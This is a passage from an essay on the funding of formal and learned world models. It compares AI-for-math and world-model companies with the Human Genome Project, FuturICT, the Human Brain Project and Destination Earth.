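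Cycorp dealt with this problem by keeping Cyc private, which prevented others from correcting or extending it. Secrecy is even worse for a model that supports safety proofs, because outsiders have to read the premises before they can trust the conclusion. A company with a learned model can avoid the problem more easily, because it can sell predictions over the internet without revealing the network that makes them.

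Companies sometimes give formal libraries away. In November 2026 the AI company Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. In *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, Axiom puts the library's size at some 16 million lines for about 7,500 pages, and invites researchers and AI agents to import it. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company wants a verified foundation on which AI agents can write software and eventually do science. Axiom therefore expects to use the library itself, and the release also advertises its agents. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a similar public collection of AI-formalised research, with a warning that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

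Companies are therefore less likely to invest in a public good, though some still may. Both of these companies, however, started from texts that mathematicians had already written, whereas a company formalising insulin deliveries would first have to pay for the observations.

### What donors pay for

Philanthropists don't need to charge anyone. In mathematics, the AI for Math Fund supports work that is important for the field but that no single university or company laboratory is likely to do. Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024) reported that the fund began in December 2024 with $9.2 million from XTX Markets, Alex Gerko's trading firm. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs the fund, XTX later raised its commitment to $18 million, which supported 29 projects in the first round, and then added $13.5 million, for a total of $31.5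 million.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* offers grants of $100,000 to $1 million for one to two years and requires all results to be public. At $150,000 per person-year, the largest grant would pay about three people for two years, which is enough for a tool or a dataset. For example, MIT News reports that two mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are using a grant to connect a large database of number theory to Mathlib. At the same rate, the entire fund would pay for 210 person-years, about a fifth of the lower estimate for Cyc.

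The fund's purpose is also to advance mathematics, and its ultimate goal is a digital assistant for mathematicians. In October 2026 three other donors, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic, committed $15 million in money and resources to mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). A world-formalisation project would need the same kind of review from people who know fields such as refrigeration, contracts and nursing.

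AI safety funders have a more direct reason to want formal world models. Britain's ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, but that is public money. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded AI safety work, has backed a much smaller effort, Sequent, through his investment company Metaplanet. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that the London start-up raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. This is an investment rather than a gift, and the proofs cover only software. Safety funders who expect dangerous AI within a few years have little use for a model that would take twenty years to build.

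### What investors expect to sell

Learned world models have attracted far more money. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, generates three-dimensional scenes from text, pictures or video. Its *Atlas* (2026) lists three uses for such models: imagined worlds for creative users, simulations of the real world, and planning for robots. The creative uses came first. The chip maker AMD wrote in *Investing in World Labs* that it expected the technology to speed up creative work right away and help train robots later. News Anyway's *Fei-Fei Li Reveals World Labs 'Tiger Mom' Style as Startup Scales Fast* (2026) reports that Autodesk, which makes design software, invested $200 million and started with entertainment. AMD then bought the whole company. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports that AMD also wanted to learn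 how the computing needs of advanced models are changing, to help plan its own products.

AMI Labs, the Paris start-up of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, has aims closer to proving safety. It intends to build systems that predict the consequences of actions and plan accordingly, "with an emphasis on safety and reliability", according to a company statement quoted by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Proving such systems safe would still require a bound on their errors.

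AMI was less than three months old when it raised over a billion dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Months later it was still doing research and had disclosed no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which relays a TechCrunch report. So investors will fund long-term research without a product, and the lack of ready users can't fully explain why they ignore formal world models. LeCun's reputation surely helped. Learned models also give investors a clearer idea of what more money would buy. World Labs says that Atlas improves as the company trains it with more computing power, whereas formalisers can't say what share of the world another million axioms would cover.

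Investors in formal methods mostly expect to sell checked software. Menlo Ventures, which led Axiom's latest funding round, argues that language models produce plausible code that may be wrong or unsafe, and that better models will not fix this. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) describes the same market. Harmonic also began with mathematical proofs, and in October 2026 it moved into checking programs and chip designs. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, says Harmonic's system rebuilt part of the lab's reactor-control software in four hours from one research paper and a 254-word prompt. Proving that the reactor itself stays within safe limits would also require a model of the reactor.

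Lanyon AI comes closest to selling formal models of physical things. It generates simulations for aerospace, propulsion and nuclear energy, and claims that the code is guaranteed to match its formal specification (Lanyon AI, 2026). Customers would still need experiments to check the specification itself.

| Company | Approach | Recent money | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | Learned world models | $1 billion raised in February 2026; AMD's purchase announced in September at about $8.2 billion | News Anyway; Infobae |
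| AMI Labs | Learned world models | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | Bloomberg Government |
| Axiom | Formal proof | $200 million, March 2026 | SiliconANGLE |
| Harmonic | Formal proof | $120 million, November 2025 | CNA |
| Lanyon AI | Formally specified simulation | $10.6 million, August 2026 | Lanyon AI |

Lanyon raised about 1% as much as AMI. Odyssey, a smaller world-model company, raised $310 million in June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). That is almost as much as Axiom's and Harmonic's rounds combined.

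### Could anyone afford it, and would it be worth the price?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported that year. At that rate they would spend $5 billion in two and a half days. They expect their data centres to earn the money back, so the comparison shows only that someone could afford a project costing billions.

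Small formalisation projects no longer need a rich sponsor. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) described a Lean library, built with the help of language models, that contained 20 formalised papers on subjects such as auctions and matching markets. It has since grown into Applied Modeling Lib, which has 38 papers and about 2.4 million lines and is meant for researchers who use commercial AI models on their laptops. The library includes the mathematics of queues, which might help with deliveries once somebody has measured the real delays.

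Nobody with enough money wants to buy a general model, which could be because the builder would collect too little of its value or because it is too unlikely to work. Suppose it would cost $5 billion and, if it worked, would be worth $50 billion to society, of which the builder could collect a tenth. With an even chance of success, the expected value is $25 billion to society but only $2.5 billion to the builder, so a government should pay for it but a company should not. If the chance of success is one in 20, the expected value to society drops to $2.5 billion, and nobody should pay. No company would build the model in either case, so an outsider can't tell from the lack of company investment which case holds.

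Governments and foundations are therefore more informative than companies, because they often pay for things they can't sell. Their reluctance to fund a world-formalisation project is only weak evidence that they expect little from it. The ERC awards its grants to individual researchers and the AI for Math Fund exists for mathematics, so neither has had to decide whether such a project is worth the money.

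Sales of narrow models would give better evidence of whether shared models are underfunded because each buyer hopes somebody else will pay, or because they have little value. A depot would get most of the benefit of a model of its own vans, so that hope couldn't explain a refusal to buy one. If many companies bought nearly identical models of cool boxes, they would be paying separately for something they could share, which would suggest that the shared version is underfunded. If hardly any companies bought a working narrow model at a price that covered its cost, low value would be the better explanation. HASH's pilots with pharmaceutical companies and Lanyon's sales to nuclear and aerospace firms could provide this evidence.

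A funder could also ask the 200 depots to pledge money towards a shared model and collect it only if the pledges covered the cost. Depots that pledged would get the model two years before the others, because otherwise a depot that wanted it might pledge nothing and wait for a free copy. If pledges still fell well short, the depots' gains probably wouldn't justify the cost, although gains to patients and vaccine distributors still might.

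Giving away a finished model for one city would test demand without any pledges. If dispatchers ignored it, price could not be the reason. OpenCyc was a poor test of demand because Cycorp had left out most of the rules.

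## How the Human Genome Project won support, and where the comparison fails

Through the Human Genome Project, governments have already paid for one enormous shared description and given it away. The project sequenced human DNA, which means it worked out the order of the molecule's units, called base pairs. There are about three billion of them, and biologists write them with the letters A, C, G and T. Genes are stretches of DNA that cells use as instructions, mostly for making proteins.

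People who build formal libraries have long compared their plans with the Human Genome Project. In *System Description* (2000), Franke and Kohlhase presented MBase, an online store of formal mathematics. They described the QED manifesto as a call for a kind of "human genome project" for researchers who automate deduction, and offered MBase as an attempt to revive it. Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, mocked the comparison and suspected the MBase team of thinking that "if you promise more, you get more". The genome project's planners did promise a lot, but they won over most biologists only after postponing the part that alarmed people most.

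### A lost donation and the bomb laboratories

In his history *The Gene Wars*, Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician who worked on genome policy for the US Congress, traces the idea for the Human Genome Project to a $36 million donation for a telescope. The University of California had to return the money when another donor agreed to pay for the whole telescope. Robert Sinsheimer, the biologist who ran the university's Santa Cruz campus, hoped that an equally grand plan in biology might bring the donation back. In May 1985 he invited a dozen experts to discuss sequencing the human genome. They thought it sensible to map the genome and improve the technology, but concluded that sequencing all of it was not yet feasible. Sinsheimer then approached several foundations, but none offered any money.

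The US Department of Energy had its own reasons to be interested. It and its predecessors had funded decades of research on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the available methods could not show whether survivors had passed on extra mutations to their children. Charles DeLisi, who ran the department's health research, thought of sequencing the genome in October 1985 while reading a draft report on inherited mutations. The department also had national laboratories full of engineers and supercomputers, which would need new work if spending on nuclear weapons fell. The prospect of new work for the laboratories appealed to Senator Pete Domenici, whose state of New Mexico had two of them. The geneticist David Botstein called the plan "DOE's program for unemployed bomb-makers". DeLisi moved $5.5 million from other work to start the programme in the 1987 budget year, while most biologists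 were still arguing about it.

### How the sceptics came round

Many American biologists relied on small grants for projects they chose themselves, and they feared that a large sequencing effort would use up the money. The argument peaked in June 1986 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, near New York. Walter Gilbert, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on sequencing, pointed out that laboratories were producing only two million base pairs a year. At that rate, sequencing the genome would take more than 1,000 years. A dedicated project could finish much sooner, and at $1 per base pair it would cost about $3 billion.

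*Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of the same book, describes the uproar that followed. Botstein warned against a plan that would "indenture all of us, especially the young people" to something like the Space Shuttle, and the audience applauded. Others doubted that the sequence was worth having because only about 1% of the genome had a known function. The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg imagined geneticists wading through "a sea of drivel" to reach a few islands of information. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore thought the job would take 100 years. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that would have been about right with 1985 technology.

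Supporters responded by changing the project. At a forum in July 1986 they agreed to begin with maps of the genome and better machines, and to decide about large-scale sequencing later. The plan later included simpler organisms, such as yeast and worms, whose genes would help biologists interpret human ones. Gilbert considered this a step backwards, but it allowed people with no interest in a complete sequence to support the project.

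A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, then spent about a year on the details. Its chairman, Bruce Alberts, had recently argued against big science in biology, and Botstein was a member. Alberts kept money off the agenda at first and brought in people who mapped and sequenced DNA, so that members could agree on what was technically possible. Gilbert resigned to start a company, which made agreement easier because several members felt his enthusiasm had put people off.

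Botstein presented three annual budgets: $50 million, $100 million and $200 million. The lowest would finish the project in 2025 and the highest in 2000. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, worried that committee members would choose the middle option just to seem reasonable, so he added a fourth of $500 million. The committee settled on about $200 million.

The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) recommended spending this amount, about 3% of federal spending on biological research, every year for 15 years. The committee insisted that none of it should come from existing grants. It opposed setting up one or a few large sequencing centres. It wanted competing groups to improve the scale or efficiency of each step five- to tenfold, and large-scale human sequencing to wait until they had succeeded.

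The Scientist's *NIH to Fund Genome Grants* reported in 1987 that advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, did not want to give up individual grants for a major initiative. The 1988 report gave the agency a plan that did not require giving them up, and the project formally began in October 1990.

The genome project took five years to get from a meeting that attracted no funder to a national programme. Academic hostility faded once the project brought new money that researchers could compete for, so a world-formalisation project could probably survive similar hostility. But comparing a new proposal only with the genome project leaves out the proposals that failed, including another biological catalogue from the same period. Norman Anderson, who designed laboratory instruments, and his son Leigh lobbied in the late 1970s for a national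 effort to catalogue genes and blood proteins. Senator Alan Cranston pushed for $350 million for it, but it never became a programme.

### What the project cost and delivered

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* lists American spending of $28 million in 1988, rising to $437 million in 2003. The yearly figures add up to about $3.8 billion, and annual spending first passed $200 million in 1995. Sequencing human DNA took a small fraction of the budget. The rest paid for work on other organisms, new technology, computing and research on ethics, among other things.

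Estimates of the total cost therefore depend on what they include. According to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US government's genome institute, most people agree that the planned $3 billion was close to the true cost. APM's *Human Genome Project*, from a British project managers' association, gives $2.7 billion, a figure that other sources usually state in 1991 dollars.

Large-scale human sequencing started only in April 1996. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) describes a pilot in which six centres expected to sequence about 3% of the genome in two years. The project had spent its early years mainly on maps, methods and smaller genomes. A draft followed in June 2000, with more than 150,000 gaps. In April 2003, two years ahead of schedule, the project announced an "essentially complete" sequence that covered 92% of the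 genome. Fewer than 400 gaps remained, in complex or repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not read. Another group filled them in 2022.

Sequencing also became much cheaper. Laboratories can now sequence a person's genome for less than $1,000. Comparing that price with the original $3 billion exaggerates the fall, because the project paid for much more than one sequence, and laboratories use the first sequence as a guide when they assemble later ones.

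### Free data and a private rival

Gilbert had planned to sell DNA samples, sequencing services and access to a database. He could not raise the money in 1987, partly because the stock market crashed and partly because investors were wary of competing with a government project that might give the same things away.

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators from five countries met in Bermuda to coordinate the public effort. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* explains that they agreed to release raw sequence on the internet immediately, with no period of private use, and not to seek patents. *The Bermuda Triangle* gives the deadline as 24 hours. Scientists usually shared data only when they published a paper, and a few groups worried that their governments or employers would reject the agreement. The centres could probably share the data so freely because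 their grants paid them to produce sequence, whoever interpreted it first.

Celera, a company founded in 1998, set out to sequence the genome faster and sell access to the results. Stanford Magazine's *Big Science, Big Egos, Big Money* describes the "fierce competition between public science and private enterprise" that followed. Celera could use the public data as soon as they appeared, while restricting access to its own. In June 2000 President Clinton announced the draft sequence alongside Francis Collins, who led the public project, and Craig Venter, who led Celera. By the time Celera started, the remaining work was well defined and investors could expect a product within a few years, but nobody could promise that to investors in a formal model of the world.

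A world-formalisation project could easily apply the Bermuda rules to proof tools and models of cool boxes, but not to prescriptions or delivery records, which contain private information about patients and companies.

### The claim of $141 for every dollar

Supporters of big research projects often cite the genome project's economic return. In 2011 the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation, estimated that the project and related research had generated $796 billion in economic output by 2010. Drake reports in *What is the Human Genome Worth?* that, after adjusting for inflation, this was 141 times the original federal investment of $3.8 billion. NHGRI notes that the Life Technologies Foundation commissioned the study. Life Technologies, the company behind the foundation, sold sequencing equipment.

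Battelle updated the study two years later for United for Medical Research, a group that campaigns for research funding. The Scientist's *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy* (2013) reports the updated return as $965 billion, or $178 for every dollar spent. That ratio leaves out most later federal spending on genomics, which would raise the cost to $14.5 billion and lower the return to about $66 per dollar.

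Battelle's *Impact of Genomics on the US Economy* (2013) used input-output analysis, which follows money from research budgets to suppliers and staff, and then to the shops where the staff spend their wages. Critics objected that this counted researchers' salaries as a benefit rather than a cost, and that the studies ignored spending by other countries and private investors. The economist Robert Topel argued that the right question was what the project had done for people's health. Mike the Mad Biologist (2013), in *The Human Genome Project Is Responsbile for Eleventy Gajillion Dollars*, quotes him and replies that Battelle had only set out to measure economic effects.

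That reply is fair to Battelle, but it makes the figure useless for deciding what to fund. By the same method, the wages Cyc paid its staff would count as a large benefit to Texas. The figure also doesn't separate the project's effect from what would have happened anyway. Biologists were already sequencing genes and would have continued without the project, so its benefit was what they learned sooner or more cheaply because of it. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of that benefit.

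### Base pairs and axioms

A world-formalisation project would share only some of the features that made the genome project fundable. It could acquire others through careful planning.

| Feature | Human genome | Formal models of the world | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Costs almost nothing | Costs almost nothing | Yes |
| Target | About 3 billion base pairs | No total, but a funder can fix a list of questions | Could be made to |
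| Unit of output | Base pairs, at a falling price | Lines or axioms, which vary greatly in difficulty | No |
| Division of work | Overlapping pieces of DNA | Domains that need shared definitions | Could be made to |
| Checking | Sequence a sample again | Recheck proofs; compare premises with new observations | Yes for proofs, partly for premises |
| Early results | Maps and single genes | Models of single components | Could be made to, in some domains |
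| Waiting users | Researchers looking for disease genes | Few, and most want narrow models or tools | Could be made to, if enough users share a problem |
| Sponsor with spare capacity | Department of Energy | Perhaps AI companies | Could be made to |
| Permanence | One reference sequence lasts for decades | Contracts and habits change | No, except for physical components |

The base pair was a good unit because most base pairs are about equally hard to read. Planners could set a price for each one, and a laboratory that promised a tenfold improvement could show whether it had achieved it. Wiedijk made a similar estimate for formal mathematics, using two projects to arrive at two to three person-years per megabyte of formal text. But an example in his paper shows how unreliable such an estimate is. The Jordan curve theorem states that a closed loop that never crosses itself divides a flat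 surface into an inside and an outside. A textbook may pass over it in a few lines, but users of the proof assistant Mizar had spent around four person-years on it and still hadn't finished.

A price per megabyte also leaves out the cost of observation, which AI may not reduce as much as the cost of writing.

DNA has difficult stretches too, but biologists could leave them blank and use the rest. Walter Bodmer, the keynote speaker at Cold Spring Harbor, contrasted this with a journey to Mars, where going a third of the way is pointless. With a third of the genome finished, a researcher looking for one gene has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding it there. Gilbert expected the first 1% of the sequence to be the most rewarding, because biologists would start with the most interesting regions. But a depot that has only a third of the 50 facts and rules behind an insulin schedule cannot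 certify anything.

Laboratories could divide up the genome because neighbouring pieces of DNA overlapped. If the end of one laboratory's piece matched the start of another's over a long run of letters, the two probably belonged together. Formal models are harder to join because teams may define the same term differently. One team may count a dose as delivered when it leaves the depot, and another when the patient signs for it. Both models can be correct, but if someone joins them carelessly, a dose still in the van counts as one the patient has received. Shared definitions and test cases would prevent many such mistakes, provided that the teams agree on them early. Franke and Kohlhase partly blamed QED's failure on a dispute about which logic was the right one, whereas biologists had no such dispute about the four letters of DNA.

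The National Research Council suggested checking accuracy by having an independent unit resequence a small fraction of each centre's DNA. If a centre promises at most one error in 10,000 base pairs and the unit accurately resequences 200,000 of them, it should find about 20 errors at most, so 200 would clearly indicate a problem. This check is possible because the same DNA is still in the freezer. An inspector can recheck a proof even more easily, and can buy another cool box of the same design and heat it up, but nobody can repeat last February's deliveries.

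Researchers looking for disease genes had the most obvious use for the data. They studied families in which a disease was common and looked for markers, which are recognisable differences at known places on a chromosome. If relatives with the disease usually shared a marker, the gene was probably nearby. Researchers found the approximate position of the Huntington's disease gene this way in 1983, but Cook-Deegan reported in *The Human Genome Project* that seven years of intensive work had still not found the gene itself. With an ordered collection of DNA from that region, they could have examined the region directly. The National Research Council expected such a collection to pay for itself quickly, because without one every laboratory was searching for its own pieces of DNA.

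Cook-Deegan also noted that no disease-focused group supported the programme. Its backers were mainly the molecular biologists and geneticists who had thought of it and would use the results. World-formalisation has few supporters who would use the models in their daily work. A project would need to find people who keep solving the same modelling problem separately, such as depots that each pay to test the same cool box.

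AI companies could play the Department of Energy's part in a formalisation project by writing the formal text, but they have less reason to pay for measurements. In the genome project, the department's laboratories were able to do both the measuring and the computing, because sequencing is itself a measurement.

Sinsheimer expected biologists to sequence the genome "once and for all time". They have corrected and extended the sequence since 2003, but human DNA changes so slowly that most of the original work is still useful. A model of a supply contract will not stay useful that long, however well the project is planned or funded.

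A project could copy most of the Human Genome Project's advantages if it formalised equipment but not people. The funder could list every medical cool box on sale, divide the list among test laboratories and pay them a set price for each formal model, with another laboratory retesting a sample. Insulin depots and vaccine distributors could use each model as soon as it was finished, for as long as that cool box design remained in service. The models would not prove that a delivery van would arrive on time, because that depends partly on what people do.

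## Large projects to simulate society, the brain and the Earth

A model of cool boxes leaves out the patients, drivers and managers who also determine whether insulin arrives. In 2011 the European Commission was considering FuturICT, a project of about €1 billion that would model people as well as equipment. It lost to a plan to simulate the human brain, and the Commission later funded a digital model of the Earth's weather and climate. All three teams proposed simulators, and none offered to prove that particular events cannot happen. These decisions are still better evidence of how public funders judge a model of the world than any grant for formal mathematics.

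### FuturICT and its Living Earth Simulator

In 2009 the Commission launched a competition for "flagships", research projects that would each get about €1 billion over ten years. Half would come from the EU and the rest from member states, partner institutions and companies. Swissinfo's *Big data sociology, a trend for the future?* reports that 21 teams entered and that six reached the final in 2011. The finalists received money to work out their plans, €1.5 million according to Swissinfo, while The Engineer's *UCL project awarded €1.9m to develop data-analysis facilities* gives €1.9 million for FuturICT.

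FuturICT's leaders included Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich, who studies social systems, and Steven Bishop, a mathematician at University College London. Helbing argued that society had invested heavily in particle physics and the human genome without getting any better at understanding its own economy. The project outline *FuturICT* (2012) describes three main components:

- The Planetary Nervous System would gather data on populations, movement, finance and disease.
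- The Living Earth Simulator would combine these data with models of society, the economy, technology and the environment to compute possible futures.
- The Global Participatory Platform would let citizens, companies and governments use the other two.

The simulator would use several methods, including what *FuturICT* (2011) calls agent-based simulations. The modeller gives thousands of simulated people and companies a few rules each and lets them interact. For insulin, one rule might be that patients order a spare week's doses once two of their neighbours have run short. The simulation could then show whether a shortage in one street would empty the depot. The modeller doesn't have to write an equation for panic buying, but the answer may change completely if real patients wait until five neighbours have run short.

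In *Towards a Living Earth Simulator* (2013), Paolucci, Kossman and colleagues planned a federation of methods and tools rather than one giant model. They worked at institutions such as ETH Zurich, Italy's national research council and the German AI research centre DFKI. According to Swissinfo, researchers in 25 countries were interested in the project. Nicola Guarino, who works on ontologies, wrote on Ontolog Forum's *FuturICT* page in 2010 that it had come first in a recent call.

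### Why FuturICT lost

In January 2013 the Commission chose the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. CORDIS's *Flagships of science* says the six finalists made the shortlist for their scientific excellence, possible breakthroughs and relevance to Europe's social and industrial challenges. The Commission does not seem to have published detailed reasons for rejecting FuturICT, so the explanations come mostly from FuturICT's disappointed leaders.

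Helbing thought that FuturICT was slightly ahead of its time and that the winners had better track records. Graphene research had won a Nobel Prize, and the brain team had ten years of work behind it. Bishop blamed himself for not explaining the project clearly enough. He also said the press had focused on the possible misuse of personal data, although the team had meant to give the public more control over their data.

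Other people doubted that anyone could predict society at all. In *Scientific American* in 2011, the philosopher David Weinberger asked whether a machine given all the world's data could predict the future. Helbing replied that the simulator would be more like a weather forecast, giving the probability of an event over a couple of days. *A planetary nervous system for social mining and collective awareness* (2013) compares the simulator to a wind tunnel for testing policies, and says that its predictions might be unreliable and useful only for short periods.

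Weather forecasts are much easier to check than forecasts of financial crises. A forecaster who gives many towns a 10% chance of frost can soon count how many had one. Suppose one economic model gives a 5% chance of a financial crisis each year and another gives 10%. If years are independent, ten years without a crisis have a probability of 60% under the first model and 35% under the second. Ten years without a crisis, the full length of the flagship, would therefore barely help anyone choose between the models.

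Publishing a forecast about society can also change the outcome, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. If a respected model predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, or the government may rescue it.

Comparisons between policies are even harder to check. Helbing's example was a study of violence in Jerusalem from 2001 to 2009, which his team carried out with the Graduate Institute in Geneva and the Hebrew University. They simulated four political arrangements and concluded that a return to the 1967 borders, with strict separation, would reduce violence most. The researchers could compare their model with past violence, but no one can try all four arrangements in Jerusalem under the same conditions.

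These problems don't affect every part of society equally. Traffic models can be tested against real traffic every morning, and Bishop said that the British government was trying to build a transport simulator. A narrower FuturICT might have been easier to judge, but it would have lost much of what made it a candidate for €1 billion in funding.

### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project aimed to understand the human brain by modelling it in a computer. It grew out of the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne. A caption in *Race is on for EU's $1.3 billion science projects* (Jordans, 2013) describes Blue Brain as an attempt to reverse-engineer the mammalian brain down to the molecular level. Henry Markram, who led both projects, said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years.

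Many neuroscientists thought the attempt to simulate a human brain was premature. Nobody had mapped the connections of one, and nobody could say which details a simulation needed. Researchers also had not agreed on a test of success. A simulated brain could produce realistic electrical rhythms without being able to remember a face.

The dispute became public in July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped a group of researchers in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core of their plans. In an open letter to the Commission, which more than 700 people eventually signed, critics argued that the project's approach was too narrow and its management not open enough. They called for an independent review and said they would boycott the project, and urge others to do the same, if the Commission didn't act on their concerns.

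Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, led a mediation. In its 2015 report, his committee supported much of the criticism and recommended new governance and a larger place for cognitive neuroscience. The project's board abolished the three-man executive committee, which had included Markram, and gave its duties to a broader group. In its later years the project focused more on shared data and tools than on one simulation of the whole brain.

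The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023. Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project* reports that it launched with a budget of €1 billion and had spent roughly €600 million. The project's own report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, gives €607 million including partners' contributions. European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit* (2023) puts the EU's share at more than €400 million. The EU had been expected to provide half of the launch budget. It therefore paid at least four-fifths of its half, while the other funders paid at most about two-fifths of theirs. A formalisation project that relied on partners for half its budget could face a similar shortfall.

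The money supported 155 institutions in 19 countries, which produced more than 3,000 publications. They also built a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers with circuits modelled on nerve cells, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software that continued after the project ended. But they did not produce a detailed simulation of a whole human brain. The Blue Brain Project, in its best-known result, from 2015, simulated about 31,000 neurons in a piece of young rat brain. A human brain has around 86 billion, nearly three million times as many.

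EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes a ten-year assessment for the Commission as strongly positive about the project's contribution to neuroscience. EBRAINS, the project's successor, has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although the experts were independent. The atlas and tools may well have been worth the money, though the project had not become famous for them.

Some of the most practical work had the much narrower purpose of helping surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. Researchers built models of individual patients' brains, and a French clinical trial began testing them. A surgeon can use such a model without waiting for a complete model of the brain, and can compare its prediction with what happens after the operation.

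The Human Brain Project shows that a large public funder will sometimes pay for a huge model without clear criteria for completion or customers waiting to use it. Scientific prestige and a confident leader seem to have helped the project get funding, but they didn't prevent a fight over its purpose. A more precise goal might have avoided that fight.

### Destination Earth

The European Commission's next attempt was less speculative. Its *Destination Earth* (2022) announced a "digital twin" of the Earth, a detailed simulation that would use new observations to stay close to the real planet. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which already made global forecasts for Europe's national weather services, builds the two main simulations. One covers extreme events such as floods and heatwaves, and the other climate change over decades. The European Space Agency (ESA)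 runs the website where people use the system, and EUMETSAT, Europe's weather-satellite agency, manages the data.

Users can also ask what-if questions. ECMWF's *Destination Earth moves into its third phase* gives the example of replaying a record heatwave in a world 2°C warmer. A city could then see how hot its hospitals might become in a warmer version of a heatwave that people still remember.

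The Commission has funded the project in phases. The first phase received €150 million up to mid-2024 from the EU's Digital Europe programme and, according to SwissCore's *Digital twin of planet Earth*, €55 million from the EU's main research programme. The second phase had an overall budget of €198.4 million, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2023) 1862* (2025). Together, these amounts come to just over €400 million, about two-thirds of what the Human Brain Project spent in ten years.

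The third phase of Destination Earth began in 2026 and will last until June 2028. The European Commission had set aside €25.2 million for this phase from an earlier budget, and its *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025-2027* (2026) includes €120 million for Destination Earth, with the aim of a full digital twin by 2030. ECMWF plans to link the two simulations more closely and to combine machine-learned models of the land, oceans and ice into one AI model of the Earth system.

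ESA's *The DestinE Platform* (2026) reports that the platform had more than 5,000 users by the end of 2025 and over 30 services. That isn't many users for the money, and the count doesn't show whether the platform helped anyone make a better decision. ECMWF's *Climate DT workshop held in Helsinki for Nordic and Baltic states* (2026) reports that about 20 researchers from four countries attended a two-day training course in Helsinki in October 2026. Destination Earth has reliable funding, but the European Commission's work programme for 2025 to 2027 still lists serving more users as an aim.

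### Why weather models have steady money

Weather forecasters work from main equations that physicists have known for over a century, while modellers of society lack an equivalent. These equations describe how forces move air, how heat changes its temperature and pressure, and how air carries water. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, calculates what happens in each over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation. Halving the width of the boxes requires about eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many boxes and each time step has to be half as long. Planners can therefore estimate how much computing more detail will require. Processes smaller than a box, such as the growth of a single cloud, still need approximations.

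Forecasters also test their models every few hours by comparing a short forecast with millions of new observations. They then correct the model's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and run it again. *From space to forecast* (Snell, 2026) describes satellite observations as the foundation of modern weather and climate services. Forecasters score each forecast after the event, so they can show governments how much a new satellite or computer has improved the results.

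Forecast scores may now matter more than the equations of physics. In 2025 ECMWF began running an AI forecasting system alongside its physical model. The AI system learned from past weather instead of solving the equations, and forecasters accept it because it does well on the same tests as the physical model.

Governments need forecasts every day to warn people about floods, keep aircraft away from storms and decide when to grit roads. European states have jointly funded ECMWF since 1975, and their weather services use what it produces. Many of those services also helped build Destination Earth, according to Science Business, so the Commission was extending a system that already had staff, satellites and customers. In ECMWF's *5th Destination Earth User Exchange*, the centre's head, Florian Pappenberger, likewise traces the new simulations back to decades of European work on forecasting.

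| Project | Money | Can people check its predictions? | Who needs them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuturICT | Under €2 million for the pilot | Soon for traffic, rarely for financial crises | Possibly governments, but none had committed |
| Human Brain Project | About €607 million | For parts of the brain, with no agreed test for the whole | Neuroscientists and some hospitals |
| Destination Earth | Over €400 million for two phases | Daily for weather, mostly indirectly for climate | Weather services and public authorities |

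Three projects are too few to establish a rule. The Human Brain Project won funding without meeting either condition well, and nobody can yet check a climate forecast for 2060. Climate modellers test their models against past climate and use much of the same physics that weather forecasters check every day. Public bodies also fund some models of society whose forecasts are often wrong. Finance ministries need economic forecasts to write a budget, and DARPA funded World Modelers, a programme to model problems such as food shortages. Public need may therefore be enough, but a good forecasting score makes the funding easier to defend each year.

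### What formal models would have added

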